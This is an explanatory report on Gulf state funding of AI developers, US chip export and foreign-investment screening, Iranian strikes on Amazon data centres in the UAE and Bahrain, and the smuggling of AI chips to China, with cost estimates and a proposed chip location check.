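In May 2025, during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the UAE and the US announced a joint AI campus with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. By the earlier rule of thumb, the campus could hold about 1.75 million GB300s. One gigawatt is Stargate UAE, which G42 is building for OpenAI with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank, according to Varma's *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*. The partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. In July, Just Security reported that satellite images suggested the project was still progressing despite the war with Iran.

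In May 2025, Reuters reported a preliminary agreement under which the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres there. By July 2026, G42 had received only a first batch of the 35,000 chips approved for it. That month, the United States upgraded the UAE's export status, which made large purchases much easier.

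Having the hardware in the country also gives a government local access to AI models. Abu Dhabi's permit project uses what OpenAI calls its local inference service, which runs on chips in UAE data centres. The government can keep its data under its own law, and a damaged undersea cable won't cut it off from the model. But it still depends on OpenAI for updates and permission to use the model, so it is less independent than it would be with its own model. In France, Mistral will get priority access to the campus it is planning with MGX and Bpifrance. A state that helps pay for a data centre can ask for similar terms, which would be valuable in a shortage.

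Under the 2025 agreement, the UAE promised in return to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, repeated the promise when the chips were approved in November. At $60 billion per gigawatt, matching the whole 5-gigawatt campus would cost about $300 billion, six times MGX's fund. The UAE wouldn't need to provide all of that. The BlackRock partnership aimed to raise $30 billion from investors and borrow another $70 billion, and at that ratio the $300 billion would require about $90 billion from the UAE or its partners.

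How much the UAE's promise adds to American computing power depends on what counts, since "invest in" could include buying a share of existing data centres. When MGX and its partners agreed to buy Aligned, the company had more than 5 gigawatts of capacity, counting planned sites. On a generous reading, that purchase alone would match the entire UAE campus without adding any capacity. The $5 billion for Aligned's expansion would add some, but only about a twelfth of a gigawatt at Huang's price, or several times more if Aligned's customers buy the chips. The US government hasn't published how it measures compliance. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department pressed the UAE to keep its investment promises before approving chips, so the pledge has probably had some effect.

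### How state money can harm security

The most obvious danger is that a foreign state gains control of a company's decisions. This could happen at GlobalFoundries, where Abu Dhabi's state investor, Mubadala, owns a large majority of the shares. When the company gave up its most advanced process in 2018, the United States lost one of its few candidates for leading-edge production. Cost is enough to explain that decision, but Abu Dhabi had the power to decide whether to keep paying. State investors own far smaller shares of AI developers. Even a $10 billion investment in OpenAI at a valuation of $1.25 trillion would buy only 0.8% of the company. A small shareholder's contract could still give it a veto over certain decisions, and most such contracts are private.

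An investor can learn confidential information about a company without controlling it. Before investing, a fund may ask to see the company's plans for chips, suppliers and data centres, and it may get regular updates afterwards. This information would help a competitor or a spy even if the fund never saw any code. MGX has invested in three competing developers, so information could also leak between them by accident. OpenAI seems to have considered this risk. Altman said in a 2025 court statement that investors with access to OpenAI's confidential information would lose that access if they made more than passive investments in competitors.

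State investors can also put pressure on a company over where it builds. In a message to staff that Wired published in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he thought the greater danger was large AI data centres in the Gulf. He worried that investors could gain soft power by suggesting they might invest in later rounds, which would make requests to build there harder to resist. He still decided to seek Gulf money because Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without it. This kind of pressure doesn't appear in a shareholder agreement, but Humain's dealings with xAI suggest how it might work. Humain invested $3 billion within months of the two companies announcing a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia. xAI may have wanted the site anyway, but an investor that was also offering land and power was in a good position to suggest it.

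One risk is that a state investor may have close ties to another country. US officials have worried for years about the UAE's links with China, especially G42's reported dealings with Huawei. G42 said in 2024 that it had sold its Chinese investments, but Bloomberg reported that the fund managing them had been taken over by Lunate, another Abu Dhabi company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon. If so, the Chinese connection stayed within the same circle of people even though G42 did what it had promised. Such ties are harder to trace when funds raise outside money. The public can't see who all of MGX's backers are, for example. A link to China doesn't mean that anyone passes on technology, and a state that trades with both the US and China has a lot to lose if Washington catches it doing so.

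### MGX, Binance and the Trump family

Money can also reach the officials who make the rules. In 2025, MGX invested $2 billion in Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and paid in USD1, a stablecoin from World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of money, here one dollar. The issuer backs the tokens with dollars or short-term government debt and normally keeps the interest. If Binance kept all $2 billion of USD1 and the reserves earned an illustrative 4%, the issuer would receive $80 million a year. World Liberty would have earned nothing if MGX had paid in ordinary dollars.

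Days before Trump took office in January 2025, investors linked to Sheikh Tahnoon also agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million, according to the Wall Street Journal. Within two years, the United States had approved chips for G42, which Tahnoon also chairs, and then upgraded the UAE's export status. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reported that the July 2026 rule upgrading that status included a promise to "favorably review" applications for chips and servers involving MGX.

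Senator Elizabeth Warren called the rule corrupt. She cited a financial disclosure that she said showed Trump made $263 million from the World Liberty stake, and asked the Commerce Secretary and the head of BIS to testify. Other Senate Democrats called for hearings on whether the investments had affected decisions about chips and arms sales. The Commerce Department replied that it had changed the UAE's status because the country is a major defence partner and had supported the United States in the war against Iran. The White House has said that Trump's children manage his assets in a trust and that there is no conflict of interest.

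The rule contains no evidence that the payments influenced it, but such evidence would be unlikely to appear there. The official explanation is plausible, since the UAE supported the war and the administration had favoured selling chips to the Gulf since early 2025. However, Just Security found no new security commitments from the UAE in return for the upgrade, which makes the upgrade harder to explain as an ordinary bargain between governments. Whether or not there was a corrupt deal, other countries may conclude that paying the president's family helps, and American officials may hesitate to enforce chip rules against a company that has done so.

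### How the United States screens foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. The Treasury chairs it, and its members include the departments of Defense, Commerce, Justice and Energy. CFIUS might have had to approve Emirati funding for Altman's planned chip factories.

The committee has jurisdiction over any deal that gives a foreigner control of an American business, however small the stake. Since 2020, it has also been able to review some investments that don't give control, if the business deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. It can review these only if the investor gains access to technical information that isn't public, a seat or observer on the board, or a say in important decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data. Critical technology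 mostly means technology under export controls, which includes the designs of advanced accelerators. An AI developer that starts to design its own chips may therefore bring more of its foreign investors under the committee's jurisdiction.

Most filings are voluntary. Companies file anyway because the committee can investigate a completed deal years later, and approval largely protects them from that. Two kinds of deal require a filing at least 30 days before closing:

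- The business makes or designs critical technology that it would need a US licence to export to the investor, and the investor gains control or any of the three rights above.
- The investor buys at least 25% of the votes in one of these sensitive businesses, and a foreign government owns at least 49% of the investor.

The penalty for failing to file can be as large as the deal. Sovereign funds that buy one or two percent of an AI developer are well below the 25% threshold, so the licence test matters more for them. UAE investors may have to file less often under the country's new export status, because they would need fewer licences.

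A foreign state can invest in an American-managed fund without coming under the rules for non-controlling investments, as long as the manager alone makes the decisions and the state can't control the manager and gets no technical information. Kuwait's and Temasek's investments in the BlackRock partnership probably meet these conditions. MGX can't use this exemption for its own fund because it is a foreign manager. But if MGX buys a few shares in an AI developer and gains none of the three rights, the committee has no jurisdiction.

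Once a company files a full notice, the committee has 45 days to review it and can take another 45 to investigate. It then clears the deal, clears it with conditions or refers it to the president, who has 15 days to decide. Only the president can block a deal, which is a weakness when the investor also does business with the president's family.

The committee's conditions, known as mitigation, may require the company to keep foreign shareholders out of certain buildings and computer systems, appoint American directors to oversee security, store data in the United States, or pay an outside auditor to check that it complies. The committee can also require a change in the deal. Cerebras, a Californian company that designs AI chips, agreed to sell G42 $335 million of its shares in 2024 and had to delay its stock market listing while the committee examined the sale. The companies changed G42's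 shares to non-voting ones, and the committee cleared the deal in March 2025.

### What screening misses

The Cerebras case also shows the limits of this system. G42 provided 87% of Cerebras's revenue in the first half of 2024. A customer of that size could ask for special features, for example, or even a say in which products come next. Taking away its shareholder votes doesn't reduce this influence, which comes from purchase contracts that the committee has no power over.

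CFIUS had no power over Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in the Emirati company G42 in 2024, because it covers only foreign investment in American businesses. A separate US rule covers some American investment abroad, but it is aimed mainly at China. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and the two companies gave security assurances to both governments. Those assurances depend on Microsoft's willingness to enforce them against a partner in which it has a growing interest. In November 2025, Microsoft put its total spending in the UAE at $15.2 billion through 2029, including the G42 stake.

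| Arrangement | Can CFIUS review it? |
|---|---|
| Foreign fund buys control of an American data centre company | Yes |
| Small stake in an American chip designer, with a board seat | Yes |
| Small stake with no board seat, technical information or say | Generally no |
| Loan to an American AI developer | Generally no, unless the lender gains control or rights like a shareholder's |
| Large order for chips or computing | No |
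| New data centre that a foreign company builds in the United States | Generally no, unless the land is near a sensitive site |
| American chips in a data centre in the Gulf | No, but export rules may apply |
| American company's stake in a Gulf company | No |

These gaps matter more for AI hardware than for most industries, because so much of the money takes the form of loans, long contracts and new buildings. If the UAE keeps its promise by building new data centres in the United States, the committee may be unable to review them, although it could review the purchase of an existing operator. Loans are a similar problem, because a developer that owes a state fund several billion dollars may find it harder to refuse the fund than to refuse a shareholder with a 1% stake, especially when the loan is due for renewal.

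The Trump administration's investment policy of February 2025 proposed to close one of these gaps by expanding the government's authority over new construction by investors from hostile countries. It also proposed a fast track for allied investors that keep their distance from China. For Gulf funds, the fast track is likely to matter more than the expanded authority. It would reward them for cutting ties with China, but only if officials check whether those ties have ended or just moved to a sister company.

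### The case for taking the money

Supporters of Gulf investment argue that AI companies need more capital than private investors can easily provide. Broadcom's partnership to supply Anthropic and OpenAI could need about $700 billion for 20 gigawatts, on the earlier estimate. AI companies worldwide raised a record $416.6 billion in the first half of 2026, and MGX's fund alone equals 12% of that. But capital is scarcer for some companies than for others. Bloomberg News reported in November that investors had ordered nearly seven times as many shares as Anthropic was offering, so by then Anthropic could probably have managed without money from any particular state. OpenAI had raised half of its $30 billion target by mid-November, and without the UAE it might have had to accept a lower price or build less.

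A stake may also tie the investor to American technology. MGX would lose billions if someone stole Anthropic's models and sold them cheaply, so it has a financial reason to protect them. G42 gave up Chinese equipment to work with Microsoft, which is the best evidence that partnership can change behaviour. The tie is weaker than supporters sometimes suggest, because the investors also invest elsewhere. Just Security cites MGX's French campus and Saudi Aramco's investment in Pasqal, a French quantum computing company, as signs that Gulf states want options outside both the American and Chinese systems.

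David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, argued in 2025 that if the United States refused to work with the Gulf states, they would turn to China. The argument was weak for chips that year. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025 and that most or all of them would stay in China. The UAE alone was hoping for 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. Huawei's output has grown since, but Chinese developers want those chips too. The argument is stronger for money. A Gulf fund that American companies turned away could immediately invest in Chinese AI developers and chip factories, which would probably welcome the investment.

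A developer that takes money from a state can limit the state's influence by selling non-voting shares, refusing to share technical information and deciding where to build before it starts raising funds. These terms are easiest to get when several investors are competing for its shares. OpenAI had less choice in October 2026. A developer that expects to need new funding every few months may do better to settle such limits early, while it can still turn investors down.

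## What happens when data centres stand in a war zone?

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged a third one in Bahrain. Six months later, Amazon told customers that it could not recover some of their data. The huge AI campuses that the Gulf states are planning are separate from these three buildings, but they will be within range of the same weapons.

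### The strikes and the outage

Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), opened data centres in Bahrain in 2019 and in the UAE in 2022. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, called the Iranian attack on AWS the first use of physical force against a public cloud. AWS reported structural damage and power failures, and water from fire-fighting did further damage in some places.

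About 60 AWS services in the region went down at first, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The bank ADCB's app and contact centre stopped working. The ride-hailing company Careem and the delivery company Talabat also had trouble but recovered within days, as AWS customers moved to data centres in Europe, the United States and Asia. EnterpriseAM, a business news outlet, also moved its website but had to restore missing data by hand from its local computers.

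*AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed responsibility for the strikes on Amazon's data centres and said it had attacked the company for supporting the US military. RUSI's analysts suggested that Iran also wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf, hurt American technology companies and disrupt daily life. They thought it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the data centres were used for military work.

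The damage in Bahrain got worse in April, when a second group of data centres failed and the country's whole AWS region went offline. At the end of the month, Amazon said repairs in the UAE would take several more months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).

The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire on 17 June, but it collapsed in July. Iran then fired on a data centre in Askar, Bahrain, on 18 and 21 July and on another in Zallaq on 24 July, according to ICT Business, which cited data from the conflict monitor ACLED. Iran's stated reason was that the United States had bombed a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (2026). Iran claimed to have destroyed the Amazon site. Independent satellite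 images confirmed damage in both towns but could not show how severe it was, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*. The July strikes caused no new outage, because Amazon had already moved its customers elsewhere.

On 15 September, AWS said it could not restore data that customers had stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three parts of its UAE region. Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that work on the other two parts was continuing. Amazon plans to replace the lost equipment in the UAE and has promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027. As of early December, nine months after the first strikes, it does not appear to have given a reopening date for either country.

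The Revolutionary Guard also released a video threatening Stargate UAE, the one-gigawatt campus that G42 is building for OpenAI. There is no public report of a hit on the campus. But by mid-September nobody had signed a lease for OpenAI's part of the site, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware). The war and slow US approval of chip exports are both likely reasons for the delay.

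### Why the backups failed

Cloud companies guard against breakdowns by dividing each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres with their own power and cooling, far enough from the other zones that a fire or flood shouldn't reach two of them. AWS keeps the zones in a region within about 100 kilometres of each other so that they can copy data to each other almost instantly.

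This works well if zones fail independently. Suppose a region has three zones, each with a 1% chance of a disastrous fire in any year. The chance that at least two burn in the same year is about 0.03%. If there is also a 1% yearly chance of an attack that hits two zones at once, the chance of losing at least two zones in a year rises to about 1.03%, roughly 35 times as high. Making each building more fireproof would hardly change that figure, because nearly all the risk comes from the attack.

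Losing a second zone does much more harm than losing the first. Many databases keep a copy in each of three zones and accept a change only when two copies agree. With one zone left, no second copy can confirm that the remaining one is up to date, so the database may stop accepting changes. The remaining zone also has too few computers. If the zones normally run at two-thirds of capacity, two can do the work of all three, but one can do only half of it.

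Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, wrote that standard cloud redundancy failed because several sites were damaged at once. Amazon gave a similar explanation for Bahrain, saying that the damage had spread over several zones and exceeded what the design could withstand.

Even a backup in a second region may be too close to the original. A company in the UAE might reasonably have kept its backup in Bahrain, a different country with a separate power grid, but Iran hit both on the same morning. If the company's main copy was in the UAE zone that Amazon has given up on, it has lost both copies.

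A backup in Europe or Asia would have survived, but some governments require companies to keep sensitive data inside the country. These rules protect the data from foreign courts but make it easier to destroy. Estonia has addressed this problem by keeping copies of its most important state records in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, where Estonian law still applies to them. A Gulf state could do the same if it found a host country it trusted outside missile range.

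### What can move and what can't

A banking app can run on ordinary servers almost anywhere. If the bank has a recent copy of its data abroad and has practised switching to servers there, it can restore the app within hours.

Running an AI model for users is nearly as easy to move. The developer needs a copy of the model weights and normally keeps several. Sending one terabyte of weights over a 10-gigabit connection takes less than 15 minutes. Finding free accelerators at the other end is harder. A developer with ten equal sites could absorb the loss of one by running each at 90% of capacity, but a tenth of its chips would normally sit idle.

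A training cluster can't move in the same way. Training a large model can take tens of thousands of accelerators, which constantly exchange results through short, fast connections. Damage to the network or cooling can stop the whole run even if most of the chips are intact. The developer saves its progress regularly, so it may lose only a few hours of work, but it can't continue until it finds another cluster of similar size. Renting 35,000 replacement GB300s for six months at the retail rate of $5.00 an hour each would cost about $770 million, if that many were available in one place.

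The strikes on Amazon provide only indirect evidence about this danger. The services known to have failed were mostly ordinary business software, which is the easiest kind to move elsewhere. If a similar attack had hit a large training cluster, fewer people would have noticed on the first day, but the cluster would have been much harder to replace.

### What does the risk cost?

The war makes a data centre more expensive even if Iran never hits it. Just Security assumed that the war would delay construction of a data centre in the UAE by six months, add 10% to the cost of everything except the computing equipment, and require war insurance costing 0.5% of the capital cost each year. It considered these assumptions fairly conservative.

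In an illustrative case, a 100-megawatt site costs $4 billion, including $1.2 billion for the building, power and cooling. Jensen Huang's estimate of $60 billion per gigawatt would make the total $6 billion. The extra construction costs $120 million, and insurance costs $20 million a year.

The half-year's delay costs more than either. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, shares two authors with the later Just Security article. In its model, a 100-megawatt site of Nvidia GB200s brings in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. A six-month delay reduces the lifetime value of such a site in the United States by $353 million, out of about $10 billion. The loss is much smaller than six months of revenue because most of that revenue arrives late instead of disappearing.

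The model also covers a longer war, with a one-year delay, 20% higher construction costs and insurance at 1%. The table applies both sets of assumptions to the $4 billion site. It uses the American figures for delay and discounts twelve years of insurance at an illustrative 8% a year.

| Cost | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | $353 million | $543 million |
| Extra construction cost | $120 million | $240 million |
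| Insurance over twelve years | $150 million | $300 million |
| Total | about $620 million | about $1,080 million |
| UAE returns compared with US returns, in the model | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

In the model, returns in the UAE before the war were 3.5% higher than in the United States, mainly because the average project there took 22 months instead of 24. A short war lowers the UAE's relative returns by 5.2 percentage points, and a long one by 11.3. The totals in the table are about 6% and 11% of the site's $10 billion lifetime value, so the simple sum comes close to the full model's results.

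The insurance assumption now looks optimistic. *The cost of 'war insurance' in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (Hoffman, 2026) reported that a policy covering $100 million of damage cost $250,000 a year before the war and $5 million in early April. At the April rate, insuring the whole $4 billion site would cost $200 million a year, ten times the short-war assumption. Prices may not stay that high, but a yearly premium above roughly 1.2% of the site's cost would cancel the UAE's original advantage, even without any delay or extra construction cost.

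A developer may also be unable to buy enough insurance. Even before the war, insurers would cover a single property for at most $3 billion, less than the example site would cost, and they have since reduced their limits.

The UAE may not have had much of an advantage to lose. *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, a paper from the research organisation the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), compared a 100-megawatt site in the UAE with one in the United States and found that they cost about the same to build and run. The comparison left out differences in the time needed to connect to the grid, which is the advantage that matters most in the Carnegie model. On GovAI's figures, any extra cost from the war would make the UAE more expensive than the United States.

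A Gulf site with eager local customers could still be worth more than an American one, despite the risk of war. In the Carnegie model, 5% more revenue raises a site's lifetime value by about 8.5%, which is more than a short war lowers it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that good data on the war's effects are scarce, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact percentages.

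### Protecting a site

Gulf air defences have stopped most of what Iran has fired. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, gives figures up to 6 May:

| Weapon | Launched | Hit something | Share that hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles | 2,201 | 150 | 7% |
| Drones | 5,208 | 253 | 5% |

Soliman, a senior fellow at the Middle East Institute in Washington, concludes that defending data centres is feasible, but the figures can also support a gloomier view. The 403 weapons that got through average about six a day, and a few of them put two countries' AWS regions out of action. Interceptors can also run short, and RUSI's analysts think one of Iran's aims was to use up the Gulf's stock.

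Governments could place air defences around the largest data centres or rely on the systems that protect the whole country. Soliman expects national protection to cost more, because a single site is easier to defend than an entire territory. But an interceptor battery beside a data centre isn't available to protect a hospital or desalination plant.

An owner can also harden a site by strengthening the buildings, surrounding them with earth banks, and installing spare power and cooling equipment. This should help most against near misses such as the one in Bahrain on 1 March. Tom's Hardware reported in September that the UAE was considering underground data centres. These would protect the chips better, but they would still need electricity from outside and a way to shed heat.

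Hardening is fairly cheap compared with the equipment it protects. If it added 20% to the non-computing cost of the example site, the owner would pay $240 million to protect $2.8 billion of computing equipment. Even without counting lost revenue, that would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of losing the equipment over the building's life by about nine percentage points.

Soliman also recommends spreading capacity over several sites. That conflicts with the UAE's plan for a single 5-gigawatt campus, which would hold far more computing capacity than any building Iran has hit so far. Five one-gigawatt campuses would be harder to destroy all at once, but each would need its own power supply and defences, and the largest training runs would be harder to split between them than to run at a single site.

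Spare capacity abroad is the only one of these protections that still works after a site is gone. It suits ordinary cloud services well. For AI, it means either leaving expensive accelerators idle or agreeing in advance which work will stop in an emergency. For example, a developer could pause its research for a few weeks to keep its products running.

### Who pays for the damage?

Host governments pay for most of the air defence, with American help. The site's owner normally pays for hardening and insurance. In many Gulf projects, the state also supplies the capital, which greatly reduces the risk to American companies, according to Soliman. If G42 owns the chips at Stargate UAE, a strike would destroy G42's property, and OpenAI would lose the use of it. OpenAI could still suffer badly if it had promised that computing power to its customers.

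Amazon's customers had less protection. Cloud contracts usually exempt the provider from liability for damage caused by acts of war, and many ordinary commercial insurance policies do not cover it. A small company that kept the only copy of its records in Bahrain may be unable to claim compensation from either Amazon or an insurer.

RUSI's analysts ask whether governments should require physical protection for data centres that foreign companies own. A government that relies on such a site for banking or health care has good reason to do so, because the owner will otherwise spend only enough to protect its own profits. But most governments don't know which data centres their essential services depend on, so they would first have to find out.

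### Is a data centre that serves an army a lawful target?

Under the laws of war, an object counts as civilian, and an army may not attack it, unless it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Even when a target passes this test, the attacker must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. These rules appear in a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Neither Iran nor the United States has ratified it, but lawyers widely regard the main principles as binding on all states.

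A data centre is a lawful target if an army owns and uses it, but not if all its customers are civilian. Many cloud data centres may fall between these cases. AWS hosts Maven, an American military system built by the software company Palantir, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the US military also uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude models but hasn't disclosed whether the strikes affected its work.

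Iran can therefore point to real military use of Amazon's cloud. That doesn't make every Amazon building a lawful target, because the law applies to the particular object under attack. Amazon doesn't publish which customers use which site, and an outsider can't easily find out. The Revolutionary Guard told Iranian state media that the March attacks were meant to identify what part the data centres played in supporting enemy forces. This weakens Iran's case, since an attacker has to do what it can to verify a target before firing.

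If an army can move its cloud software to a data centre in another country within minutes, destroying one building gives the attacker little military advantage, while customers of a local bank that uses the same building may suffer for weeks. The argument for attacking a cluster used to train battlefield AI would be stronger, because the army couldn't replace it quickly and fewer civilians would depend on it.

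The July strikes are harder to defend than the March ones. The Bahrain region had been offline for about three months, so the strikes could disrupt hardly any military work. Iran described the attack as retaliation for the bombing of its nuclear plant, but an enemy's unlawful attack doesn't turn a civilian building into a military target. RUSI's analysts note that the United States and Israel have attacked civilian infrastructure in Iran, including digital infrastructure, but they don't treat this as a justification for Iran's strikes.

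Cloud companies could reduce the uncertainty by keeping military work in separate buildings. Civilian customers would then have a stronger legal claim to protection, though this helps only if the attacker respects it. Separation would also make the military buildings easier to identify, and armies would lose some of the benefit of sharing a huge pool of computers, which is partly why they use commercial clouds.

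### Can the Gulf still become an AI hub?

Soliman argued in May that Iran's strikes, which were meant to make investors nervous, had failed. The Gulf still had money, energy and a good location, and the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar were together planning 8–10 gigawatts of AI computing. Their sovereign funds can wait decades for a return, so a few successful drone strikes shouldn't deter them. Brookfield confirmed that its data centre venture with Qatar would go ahead.

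The argument about money has held up best, because MGX closed its new fund and OpenAI signed its Abu Dhabi agreements after Soliman wrote. But state investors can also invest elsewhere, as MGX is doing in France.

The case for the Gulf's location is weaker. Soliman calculates that a signal takes 25–40 milliseconds to travel from the Gulf to users in South Asia and back, compared with 150–200 from the east coast of the United States. In OpenAI's tests, its Jalapeño chip took at least 1.6 seconds to answer with the largest model, so the longer journey from the United States would add roughly a tenth to the response time. That matters for live conversation but much less for an agent that works for an hour. Data centres in India would be closer still to most of these users. GovAI also found that energy was cheaper in the United States.

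Soliman also compares the Gulf with Taiwan, which built the world's leading chip industry despite decades of Chinese threats. But China has never bombed TSMC, and TSMC's customers had almost no alternative, whereas an AI developer worried about the risk in Abu Dhabi can build in Texas if it can get enough electricity.

A Just Security article written after the ceasefire collapsed argued that the war had damaged the Gulf's main attraction, the speed of building there. Strikes disrupted ports, delayed materials and made them expensive. The UAE also depends on foreign engineers, who can leave. By one estimate, only about 15% of its AI specialists were educated in the country, compared with more than 90% in Israel. The article predicted that cloud companies would hesitate to build more in the region while Amazon's sites were offline.

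Events since May support the more cautious view of foreign companies' largest projects, but not of the Gulf's own projects. Abu Dhabi will probably keep building, because it has the money and wants AI computing under its own law. It can use much of that capacity to run models for its government and nearby customers, and it can move that work elsewhere if there is another attack. A developer choosing where to train its next model has more to lose and more alternatives. OpenAI's decision on a lease at Stargate UAE will therefore be better evidence of foreign confidence than construction progress there.

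## Could a host country lose, leak or seize the hardware?

A country that hosts AI chips can lose control of them without a war. A local buyer may smuggle them to China, a thief may copy a model stored beside them, or a data centre may rent them to a Chinese developer. The host government could also seize the chips or threaten to cut off their power. Smuggling is the best documented risk. Theft of a model would probably hurt an AI developer more than the loss of chips, because the developer can replace chips but can't make a stolen model secret again.

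### How many chips have been smuggled?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smugglers usually get around the rules by having a company in a third country buy the chips and send them on. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 they had moved computing power equal to about 660,000 H100s into China, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is roughly a third of China's total computing power, and seven or eight times what the United States approved for G42 in November 2025, assuming a GB300 does the work of 2.5 H100s.

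Epoch AI combined two estimates. One starts from court cases and press investigations, which allege that about 282,000 H100 equivalents were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI then adjusts for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody noticed. In a simplified version, if 80% of the allegations are true and investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the total is

282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 = about 900,000

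Epoch AI's own result from this method is lower, about 530,000, partly because it discounts the largest cases further. The other method multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by their typical sales and gives about 700,000. The two results are fairly close, but both use some of the same press reports.

The total depends most on the detection rate. In the simplified version, a rate of 80% gives 282,000 and a rate of 10% gives 2.3 million. Epoch AI based its middle value of about 25% partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling.

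Other evidence also suggests a large smuggling trade. CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with wide uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction, but such gaps can also have innocent causes, such as goods that only pass through a port.

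### Prosecutions and Megaspeed

The largest prosecution concerns $2.5 billion of servers made by Super Micro, an American manufacturer. In March 2026 US authorities arrested one of its co-founders, who has pleaded not guilty. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the company's compliance team counted 2,107 servers at a buyer's site in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that these were dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. They also allege that a Taiwanese broker helped deceive Commerce Department inspectors that December. The broker pleaded guilty in November 2026. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

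Smaller cases follow a similar pattern. In October 2026 a Californian businessman was charged, after an FBI investigation, with using false paperwork to send more than $300 million of servers to China through third countries, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). In another case, prosecutors in Taiwan allege that 74 of 130 servers reached China.

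Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, has attracted the most scrutiny of any buyer. It imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade. Bloomberg counted at least 136,000 Nvidia chips in those imports, but Nvidia's inspectors found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nvidia later said it had found the missing hardware in other warehouses, but did not say how many chips it found.

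Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed still imported at least 17,544 GB300s that November, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). That is half as many as the United States approved for G42 the same month. Nvidia imposed the ban itself, so these imports weren't necessarily illegal, but they suggest that a chipmaker can lose track of its products once it sells through server manufacturers. Bloomberg also found that Nvidia had undercounted the chips Megaspeed bought through such partners by 50,000.

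Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reported in November that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed. On 8 December, prosecutors added a defendant to the Super Micro case and alleged that some of the diversion was on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. If the allegation is true, Epoch AI may have counted some chips twice, because it treated Megaspeed and the Super Micro scheme as separate cases.

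Host governments can help by checking what arrives and what leaves. Malaysia's trade minister said in March 2025 that Washington had asked the country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025). Malaysian officials recorded Megaspeed's imports eight months later. Finding out where chips go after they clear customs is harder, and the Super Micro case shows that an announced inspection can fail badly.

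### Location checks

A chip could help to prove where it is. In the most promising method, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. The server times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond,

greatest possible distance in kilometres = 150 × reply time in milliseconds

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 6 milliseconds, the chip is within 900 kilometres, so it could be in Malaysia but not in China. A reply from the nearest part of mainland China, almost 2,000 kilometres away, would take at least 13 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip appear farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it appear closer. The check fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, and it needs trusted servers fairly close to every approved site. A slow network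 can also make an honest owner look suspicious.

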